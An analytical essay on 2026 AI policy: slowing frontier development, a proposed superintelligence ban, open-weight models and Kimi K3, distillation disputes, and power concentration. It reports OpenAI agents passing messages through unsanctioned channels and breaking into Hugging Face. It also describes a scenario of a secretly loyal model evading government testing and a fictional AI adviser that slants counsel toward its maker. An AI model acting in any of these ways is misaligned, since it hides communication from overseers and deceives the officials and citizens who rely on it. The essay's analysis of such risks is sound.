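A and B each do better by releasing early, whatever the other does. Both therefore release early and get 1, though both could have had 3 if both had waited. A rule that binds both would solve the problem, which explains why a company might ask for a law instead of just behaving well.

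Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Freedom Bunker's hostile account, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he called this delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase about half of a three-month lead. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

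It is harder to prove that competition has already made companies careless. In early July, OpenAI paused some of its tests after agents overloaded their shared software store, which they had been using to leave one another messages. OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were communicating again. The restart looks hasty, but Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's decisions, so we can only guess that commercial pressure was the reason.

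Competition can also push companies toward safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies, he writes, then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into a race for superintelligence as well as safety, and that even Anthropic's own safety standards are far too low.

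### What companies would do with the time

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. The models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believes that an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of ability, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists how he would use the time, including more testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also wants the public to have time to decide how to use the technology.

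His most specific proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, with an exception for safety work. In the example above, where each generation halves the time to the next, a 90-day wait would limit developers to about four generations a year, which is still very fast. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Andrew Yoon of the safety nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

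Time also helps only if researchers can tell when a model has become safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict a model's dangers. If they are right, researchers might still be unable to tell whether a model is safe after a fixed wait.

Governments would find a speed limit on AI development hard to verify. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* compares such a limit with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but left out underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. From outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same as one where it is answering users' questions. This is a strong objection to an agreement with China, but a weaker one to a domestic limit in the United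 States, where the government could require companies to let inspectors in.

### Supervision or prohibition

People who fear loss of control want very different things for the leading companies, though critics often treat them as one movement. Amodei would let those companies continue under supervision. In November he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported his September plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

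Others would stop the leading companies too. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. The government could dissolve companies that broke the law, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could disempower humanity. The first half is loose enough that a strict official might apply it to models already on sale. The bill has little chance in Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times'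 *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are closer to this side. Both signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. LeCun thought the companies were using the two scientists' warnings, but the policy Hinton and Bengio signed would forbid the superintelligence those companies are racing to build.

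The charge of helping incumbents applies much more to supporters of supervision. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that Amodei's rules would strangle new companies that lack Anthropic's money. Westover and Sheffield, who want development halted, have a related fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition is making AI more dangerous, but argues that Amodei's company should not set the pace because it is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares.

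Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants his rules to apply only to frontier companies. This would protect a start-up that makes small models, but not one trying to reach the frontier, which might take Anthropic's customers. But limiting how fast the leading companies advance could help a challenger by giving it time to catch up. The limit would preserve the companies' current ranking only if it also applied to every company that caught up.

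A permanent ban would cost the incumbents more than anyone. Karpf notes that Anthropic has been telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion, and much of that presumably depends on systems that Sanders and Casar would outlaw, so their proposal is hard to see as a favour to Anthropic. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release in which Sanders says "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules".

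Their temporary pause might still help incumbents. Companies could presumably keep selling their existing models while no newcomer could train a better one. After the pause, the new department would decide who could deploy advanced systems. If it approved only a few companies, they would have the protection from competition that Stigler described.

### Whether fewer developers would be safer

People who fear loss of control can also argue that a smaller industry would be safer. Three companies would be easier to watch than thirty and could more easily agree to wait for one another, and there would be fewer chances for somebody to be careless. Amodei argues that a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, though he doesn't call for fewer companies.

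Suppose each of *n* developers has the same chance *p* of losing control of a dangerous system in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 2% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one does is 9.6% with five developers and 4.0% with two. These numbers are invented, but for any fixed chance per developer, fewer developers means less risk.

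But *p* may not stay fixed. If the two survivors race each other harder than the five did, and each one's risk rises to 4.9%, the advantage of having fewer developers disappears. Two developers are enough for a race. The New Indian Express describes a model of exactly two competitors by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its parameters are the gap between the two, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize. Depending on these, both may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the other speeds up to overtake it. The bigger the winner's advantage, the less room there is for agreement. Reducing an industry from five companies to two does not reduce that advantage, and may increase it if the winner would then have the market to itself.

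A second reply is that companies can hide their mistakes. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, more than a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. It later told a security conference that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, though the investigators wrote that they had noted any important removal. One commenter on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American plane crashes.

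Small companies also keep secrets, and may have fewer staff to notice faults in their models. But when only two or three companies have frontier models, few outsiders can study a comparable system and discover the same faults. Supervision can make up for this if inspectors have the same access as employees and can publish what they find.

The third reply is that a failure spreads further when everyone uses the same few systems. In July 2026 a group of companies led by Microsoft wrote in an open letter defending open-weight models, quoted by Willison, that relying on a few closed ones creates "single points of failure". Suppose that customers divide equally among *n* developers, that each developer has a fault in a given year with probability *p*, and that a fault harms only that developer's customers. The expected share of customers harmed each year is n × p × 1/n, or *p*, so the average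 doesn't depend on the number of developers. But a single failure harms a fifth of customers when there are five developers and half of them when there are two. Having fewer developers is therefore worse if the damage grows faster than the number of customers affected, as it would if half a country's hospitals lost their records at once and could not take each other's patients.

This reply applies best to faults in products that people depend on. A system that escaped and copied itself across the internet would affect more than its developer's customers, so the number of developers who might let one escape matters more than the size of each. People therefore have a reason to want more developers if they mainly fear a shared fault, but fewer if they mainly fear an escape, provided that the remaining developers do not race each other.

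### What they concede about company power

Some people who fear loss of control also fear the power of AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei recalled that businesses such as the East India Company had become powerful enough to capture states or behave like them. He worried that AI would soon be so capable that "it cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and wanted checks on both. Under his proposal, the government could block a dangerous model, but only for a few listed risks and with protection against political favouritism. In November he added that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves, and that obeying a safety law should not shield a company from lawsuits.

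These are substantial concessions from the head of a leading company, and they answer part of the concentration concern, but they do not settle who would enforce the checks. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei's November essay has pages on aligning AI but does not address how to align the officials who could switch it off. That is unfair to the June essay, which covers the abuse of state power at length. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, had a better criticism. He liked the November proposals but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported was much weaker, and that people should judge the company by its lobbying.

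Some forms of slowdown would strengthen the companies' position. After Amodei's September essay, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding a model reduces misuse by outsiders but does little to prevent loss of control. The Hugging Face attack, for example, came mostly from a model that OpenAI had never released. The longer companies improved their systems in private, the further ahead of everyone else they would be, which is the imbalance that Howard feared.

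## The case for open access to AI models

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who uses it. Supporters of open access think this protects the public from control by a few companies, and many think it makes AI safer. In 2023 more than 1,800 people, including LeCun and the security expert Bruce Schneier, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. They conceded that people could abuse open models but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and they argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power.

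In July 2026, some of the world's largest companies made a similar case to the US government in response to a Chinese model and reports that officials might ban it.

### Kimi K3 and the talk of a ban

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. According to Fortune (2026), Moonshot promised performance close to that of Anthropic's Fable 5 at a fraction of the cost. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all models, though Moonshot said it still trailed the most powerful proprietary ones.

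American companies were already switching to Chinese models to save money, and some officials had wanted to stop them for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four proposals. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would cut off American access to them without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains. Security agencies considered an advisory against using Chinese AI, and the White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation blocked all four proposals, but some of those officials had left by the time Kimi K3 appeared.

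David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, wrote that the leading closed developers were "already a duopoly" by revenue and wanted the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies proposed a ban on open-source models every three to five months. If so, incumbents were doing roughly what people worried about concentration expect. But this claim comes from one anonymous source, and Anthropic denies ever asking for a ban. The episode is also an imperfect example of fear of AI, because officials complained in public mainly that China had stolen American technology, a complaint that could apply to any technology.

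No ban had followed by the autumn. The White House's framework for examining models before release explicitly left open models alone once developers had published them, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) said that the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the alleged copying.

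In July, though, the threat looked real enough to alarm much of the industry. Nearly 200 start-ups appealed to the White House on 23 July. The next day 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, which appears on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* points out that the original list left out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the companies with most to gain from a crackdown. Google signed on the Saturday. OpenAI had signed by Friday evening according to News Anyway, or over the weekend according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. The letter had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, but Anthropic did not sign.

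### Access and competition

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute compares costs on hacking tasks it uses to test models. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro cost $0.28. The online bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

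Open models can also lower prices for people who never use them. Any number of hosts can sell the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a customer when a closed model does it and $8 when an open model does it, and the open model costs $1. The customer comes out $7 ahead with the open model, so the closed developer cannot charge more than $3. If the open model's version were worth only $4, the closed developer could charge up to $7, and if the open model could not do the task at all, up to $10. Open weights therefore restrain prices least on the hardest tasks. Dario Amodei, replying for Anthropic on 27 July, agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases".

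The same competition makes it hard for a developer to recover its training costs. In the example, the $1 goes to whoever runs the model, leaving nothing for the company that made it. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". Moonshot did have a practical reason to let others host Kimi K3, because within days of the launch it ran short of computing power and stopped accepting new subscribers. Zixuan Li, a product director at the Chinese developer Z.ai, said in November 2025 that Chinese companies publish weights partly to win acceptance overseas. Li called this necessary "right now", according to Uren. A company that publishes weights to win customers might stop once it has them.

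### Control and defence

Customers who run a model themselves can keep their data private and adapt the model to their own work. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (Mishcon de Reya, 2026) describes using open weights when data, such as classified or legally privileged material, cannot leave the building, or when a court may want an audit trail. AISI adds that nobody can change or retire the model while customers are relying on it. A hospital might value this stability more than a lower price.

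The letter's most disputed claim is that open weights help people defend themselves. The signatories reason that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need similarly capable models to find weaknesses and respond. Their best example is Hugging Face's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's engineers first tried closed frontier models, which refused to help because the evidence was full of real attack commands. The engineers then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on their own machines. By Uren's account, it helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days.

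Mishcon de Reya observes that Hugging Face had less access to capable tools than its attackers, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. This is a serious problem with refusals, but companies could also solve it by checking who the defenders are and giving them a less restricted model, which is the kind of tiered access Mishcon de Reya prefers. But defenders would then need a company's permission, and Hugging Face would have had to get it in the middle of an attack.

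GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face because it did not refuse the company's requests, but that also makes it useful to criminals. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in November that attackers were combining hacking agents with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The agents exploited familiar weaknesses, but faster and more persistently. So open models have helped both attackers and defenders, and nobody has shown which side has gained more.

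The signatories also object that a few closed models create single points of failure, which outsiders may be unable to detect. Open weights help if a supplier goes bankrupt or cuts off a customer, because the customer still has a working copy. They also let independent researchers look for faults. They help much less if most customers download the same model. A hidden fault would then affect all of them, and the developer could not install a correction on their machines.

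### The misuse objection

Amodei objects that nobody can recall published weights. A company that runs a closed model can watch for suspicious requests, ban users, add new filters or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once other people have copies of the weights. Before publishing a model, the company can still train it to refuse dangerous requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo this training easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. Kimi K3 helped with cyberattacks without any pushback in a joint British and American test, though it was far behind the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

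Mistakes with open models can therefore last much longer. Suppose criminals can use a model to do $10 million of damage a month. If the model is closed and its developer blocks them after two months, they do $20 million of damage. If it is open and society needs two years to build better defences, they do $240 million. But they might have done most of that damage anyway if an equally capable open model was already available. The objection is therefore strongest against a model well ahead of every other open one, because its release adds the most to what criminals can already do.

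Amodei is especially worried about biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years, even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production. Programmers can often fix a software flaw within days and send the correction to everyone, but protecting people from a virus to which they have no immunity requires developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine.

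The letter does not address this point, since its argument about defence concerns only cybersecurity, but the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Amodei describes the danger in biology as a worry that tests should settle, not as a capability current models already have. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but making a weapon takes much more than answers to such questions.

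### Testing instead of a ban

Anthropic did not ask the government to ban open-weight models, Chinese or American. Amodei called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition. It would do nothing about criminals, he wrote, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nor would such a ban address his greatest fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, since the government could do this without publishing the model.

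He asked for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Mishcon de Reya thinks that exemptions should be based on capability, but that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone.

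A test that treats open and closed models alike could still forbid only open ones. Suppose an open model and a closed model can both explain how to make a dangerous virus. The closed one passes because its developer filters the answers, but the open one fails because anyone who downloads it can remove the filter. Customers could then get models this capable only from companies that sell access, even though nobody had banned open weights. Someone who thinks the danger is real may accept this restriction. Amodei hopes that better training methods will make open models safer, which would make the restriction less severe.

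His argument against a ban also applies to testing in one country. An American law cannot stop a developer in Beijing from publishing weights, and criminals would use them whether or not they had passed. Amodei acknowledges that tests would have to be global, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* suggests making access to the American market depend on passing. That would give Chinese developers a commercial reason to submit their models, but only if they cared more about American customers than about publishing quickly. Some already take precautions. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

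### The dispute over distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. Frontier companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. After Kimi K3 appeared, Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Fable in this way, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) explains that the administration was trying to distinguish ordinary distillation, which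 it supports, from covert industrial-scale copying, which it calls theft.

It is not clear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Moonshot could have used fraudulent accounts and still done most of the work itself. Neither Ball, whose employer competes with Moonshot, nor the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought distillation could explain the model's performance. A Chinese rebuttal translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, dismissed the American accusations as unsupported by evidence and a double standard. Mishcon de Reya has some sympathy with the double-standard charge, because authors have sued AI companies for training on allegedly pirated books.

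The law is unsettled too. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks breach of contract is usually the best claim against a company that distils a competitor's model. But terms of service do not bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone who trains a model on answers another person collected. Both the letter's signatories and Amodei want targeted legal and commercial remedies, so they disagree less in principle than the public quarrel suggested.

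The rules governments set on distillation will affect concentration. Amodei writes that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, and presumably it could do the same for an American newcomer. A rule against fake accounts would leave newcomers other ways to catch up, while a rule against training on any competitor's outputs would make the leaders' advantage last longer. But if competitors can cheaply copy each model soon after its release, fewer companies will spend billions of dollars to develop the next one.

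### What downloadable weights provide

Users who download a model become less dependent on its developer, but still need other suppliers.

| What a user may want | Whether open weights provide it |
|---|---|
| A way to leave one supplier | Yes, because another host can run the same model |
| Inspection | Partly, because developers often withhold the training data and code |
| Adaptation | Yes, for users with enough skill and computing power |
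| Chips to run the model | No |
| The means to train the next model | No |
| A way to reach customers | No |
| Another release | No |

Kimi K3 shows how much access to chips matters. Even if each of its 2.8 trillion parameters took up only half a byte, the weights would fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly 90 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Few people can run it at home, so most users will rent computing power from a cloud company. They can switch cloud companies more easily than they could switch from a model they have built their work around.

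A user who has a model's weights may not have the data, the code or the thousands of chips that produced them, which makes it hard to train the next model. Once a downloaded model falls behind, its owner therefore depends on somebody choosing to publish a better one.

The developer may not make that choice alone. On 16 October the Chinese government proposed requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) lists two trillion parameters among the thresholds, which Kimi K3 exceeds, though the draft exempts weights that are already public. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the government also promised easier procedures for open-source exports, such as automatic licensing. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, concludes that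 Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply, but is not doing so. An American company that replaces Claude with a Chinese open model no longer depends on Anthropic, but its next upgrade may depend on the goodwill of a few Chinese developers and their government.

Open access could spread widely without ending concentration. Every hospital in a country might run its own copy of a free model while one company made nearly all the chips, three companies rented them out, and two governments decided which models anyone could publish. Power could also be spread out without open access. If twenty developers competed with closed models and customers could switch among them in an afternoon, no developer would have much power over its customers, even though nobody could download a model. Someone worried only about concentration should prefer the twenty closed developers to the free model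 in every hospital.

### Who gains from free models

Many of the letter's signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the data centres. When a model is free, customers can spend more of their budgets on chips and data centres. The signatories asked the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They did not ask it to address concentration in chips or cloud services, which several of them dominate.

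OpenAI's position is harder to explain, because it signed while keeping its most powerful models closed, though it had published two smaller open-weight models in 2025. In an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, Altman said he feared that a handful of companies or people could end up controlling AI. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he also worried about AI escaping human control, but thought this fear could itself help a few people or companies gain control, because frightened people might "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". LeCun had made nearly the same argument in 2023, when he accused Altman, among others, of spreading the fear.

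On another podcast, *Relentless*, Altman described the choice as "AI authoritarianism or liberty", according to News Anyway. He added that every time humanity had traded liberty for safety, it had lost in the long run. That claim is much too sweeping, and seat-belt laws are a counterexample. It also gives little indication of what kind of access people should have. Users of OpenAI's closed models would still depend on OpenAI, and the letter that his company signed presents open weights as a protection against that dependence.

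In September, Scott (2026) argued in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the open-weights letter and *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement about slowing AI research, lead to the same two-tier future, in which AI spreads throughout society but a few companies keep ownership of the most powerful systems. Scott thinks this could happen without a secret agreement because both groups take private ownership for granted. Google, Meta and OpenAI all signed the open-weights letter, and some of their employees signed the other statement. A company can gain from both cheap, widespread AI and a protected lead at the frontier, which may explain OpenAI's behaviour better than Altman's remarks do.

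Scott underrates how much open weights can reduce that lead. Revolut's savings were lost revenue for Anthropic and OpenAI, and the closed companies would have little reason to complain about Chinese models if those models took no business from them. Scott grants that open weights may give researchers and organisations in poorer countries some real independence from commercial services. He is more persuasive when he argues that much of the power AI companies lose goes to other institutions with data centres, private records and specialist staff. A police force that runs its own model no longer has to accept a supplier's terms of use, including any limits on surveillance, and the people it watches have no more say than before.

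## How the three concerns differ and how their harms compare

A government could end a few companies' dominance of AI and still lose control of the technology. It could also keep AI under control but leave it with one owner. Or it could let everyone download the best models, and most people might still depend on a few suppliers. Four invented cases show how one of these outcomes can occur without another.

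### Four cases

Suppose one company owns every frontier model, and the models do exactly what it asks. The AI is under human control, so this wouldn't worry someone who fears only misalignment. But customers have to accept whatever prices and terms the company sets, and people who never use its models may live under laws it lobbied for. The government could break the company up or make it license its models to others, but only while officials can do their jobs without the company's help.

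Now suppose developers publish all the best models, and the models are equally obedient but so large that nearly everyone has to rent machines from three companies to run them. This would satisfy supporters of open access but not people who worry about concentration, because the three companies could raise prices or turn customers away. A fourth company could still enter the market if it managed to buy the chips. The real market is close to this case. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

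If thirty companies competed instead, and customers could switch between them in an afternoon, no company would have much power over its customers. Someone who worries only about concentration should then be content, and antitrust law would have nothing to correct. But if none of the thirty could control its most capable systems, a system that acted against everybody's intentions could still harm its owner, its owner's competitors and people who have never used AI. The companies or their governments could stop before such systems were built, but afterwards there may be nobody who can stop the systems.

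Finally, suppose only three companies remain and they cannot control their systems either. They would have less power than they appear to, because a company cannot rule anyone through an AI that ignores its instructions. The worst harm people fear from concentration requires an AI that obeys somebody, so it cannot fully occur when control over that AI has been lost completely.

| Case | Who is harmed | Who could correct it | Which position is satisfied |
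|---|---|---|---|
| One company owns obedient AI | Customers, competitors and citizens | Governments and courts, while they can work without the company | Loss of control |
| Open, obedient models run on three companies' machines | Customers who cannot pay or whom the hosts refuse, and victims of misuse | Regulators, other hosts and new entrants | Open access, and loss of control unless users modify the models dangerously |
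| Many companies have uncontrollable AI | Potentially everyone | Companies and governments beforehand, perhaps nobody afterwards | Concentration, and open access if the companies publish their weights |
| A few companies have uncontrollable AI | Potentially everyone | The same, with fewer companies to bring together | None, unless the companies publish their weights |

A world where many developers compete and release obedient models that anyone can download and run would come closest to satisfying all three positions. But people could still misuse the models, and the public might also gradually lose its influence over society, which none of the positions is designed to prevent.

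### From high prices to lasting power

It is easy to compare the worst version of one danger with the mildest version of another. Human extinction is worse than an expensive subscription, and a dictatorship that lasts for centuries is worse than a hacking test that gets out of hand. But both dangers come in many sizes. The harms from concentration range from overcharging to something close to permanent rule:

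| Harm | What a company needs | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| High prices | Customers with few alternatives | A new competitor or a price cap |
| Refusal of service | Customers who cannot switch in time | Another supplier or a court order |
| Political influence | Money, or officials who rely on its models for advice | Elections, disclosure rules and other sources of advice |
| Lasting power over most people | Control of armed force or the state, and a way to keep it | Possibly nothing |

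If a company overcharged 100 million customers by $20 a month, together they would lose $24 billion a year, though many would barely notice. Refusing service can hurt fewer people but do each of them much more harm, for example when a hospital loses the system that runs its records. Political influence affects people who were never customers. It also makes the smaller harms harder to fix, because a company can use it to fight a price cap or keep out new competitors.

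Severity also depends on whether people can recover. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential if humanity could never recover its full potential. By this definition, a totalitarian regime that nobody could ever remove would be existential, but high prices would not, however many people paid them.

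Grey and Segerie class the concentration of power as a systemic risk, separate from misuse and misalignment. They define a systemic risk as one that emerges from how AI fits into society, without any single actor intending it. That describes a market that drifts towards three suppliers, but by their own definitions a coup looks more like misuse, because someone who uses AI to seize a country intends to do it. The difference matters for prevention, because an investigator looking for a plot will not find one if power is shifting through thousands of ordinary business decisions.

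### Seizing power with AI

*Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, is the fullest account of the most severe harm. The nonprofit ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world. It worries about a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions, a concentration of power far beyond that of any existing monopoly.

Its main argument is that large projects have always needed the cooperation of many people, who could refuse. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Someone planning a coup needs soldiers who will follow orders. If AI systems could do all this work, a small group would no longer have to persuade anyone that its plan was acceptable.

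80,000 Hours describes three ways to turn military AI against a government. Officials might train the systems to obey a particular leader instead of the law. A country or company with much better hackers than everyone else might take over the systems or disable them. Or a developer might give its models a secret loyalty, which could work like this:

1. A few people at a leading company train a model to serve them while appearing to behave normally.
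2. The model helps to build its successors and passes the loyalty on.
3. The government tests a later model with less capable tools and finds nothing wrong.
4. The armed forces put that model in charge of weapons.
5. The model follows the secret instructions when they come.

A good audit or an employee who talked could interrupt this at several points. 80,000 Hours admits that such scenarios may sound far-fetched and that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. But it fears that a war or an arms race would lead armies to install the systems hastily. It also points out that a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take a country when they persuaded the rest of the army not to intervene.

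A company might also become so rich that it didn't need a coup. According to 80,000 Hours, no company today earns as much as 1% of the world's income. Suppose one reached 1% and then grew by 50% a year while everyone else's income grew by 3%. It would have half the world's income after about 12 years and 99% after about 24, though nothing that size has ever grown so fast for so long. If competitors caught up after three years and the company then grew no faster than they did, its share would stay at about 3%. So the argument depends much more on how long a lead lasts than on how large it is at first.

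The remaining mechanism is interference with what people know. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with a fictional company, Apex AI, which supplies the computer systems and AI advisers for a powerful government council. All the council's AI runs on Apex's technology and subtly favours Apex. When the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with a competitor, the council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Ordinary lobbyists also give officials one-sided advice, but officials usually know who employs them and can ask somebody else. In the story, citizens who ask their own AI advisers are told that the merger serves the national interest, because Apex or its merger partner made those advisers too.

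These mechanisms can reinforce one another, since wealth buys influence, which then protects that wealth. 80,000 Hours describes the economic routes as "quite speculative", and the experts it consulted disagree about which mechanism matters most.

### What market dominance does not supply

Stead and Hobbs define extreme concentration in a way that shows how much has to happen after a company wins its market. AI must help a small group to acquire power, the group must use it to severely disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Winning the market supplies some of the power. A company with nothing else would still lack:

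- command of weapons, police or government systems, which the state would have to hand over or fail to protect;
- freedom from its own staff and directors, who can refuse, leak or resign;
- a lead that competitors and foreign governments cannot close;
- a way to stop courts, voters or later leaders from undoing what it has done.

Standard Oil dominated American oil refining, but the Supreme Court still ordered its breakup in 1911. The East India Company, which Amodei gave as an example of a business that could capture states, had an army. A modern AI company without an army is much closer to Standard Oil. The worry is that advanced AI could give such a company the kind of power an army provides, for example by doing work that employees would have refused to do.

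Market dominance is not necessary for seizing power either. A head of state could buy obedient military AI from one of ten competing suppliers and use it to stay in office. Breaking up the largest AI company would do little to prevent this, and some protections against companies could make it easier. 80,000 Hours gives the example of government oversight, which might stop a company from seizing power but help an official do so. Preventing the worst outcome therefore requires watching the buyers of AI as well as the sellers.

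### Losing influence without a coup

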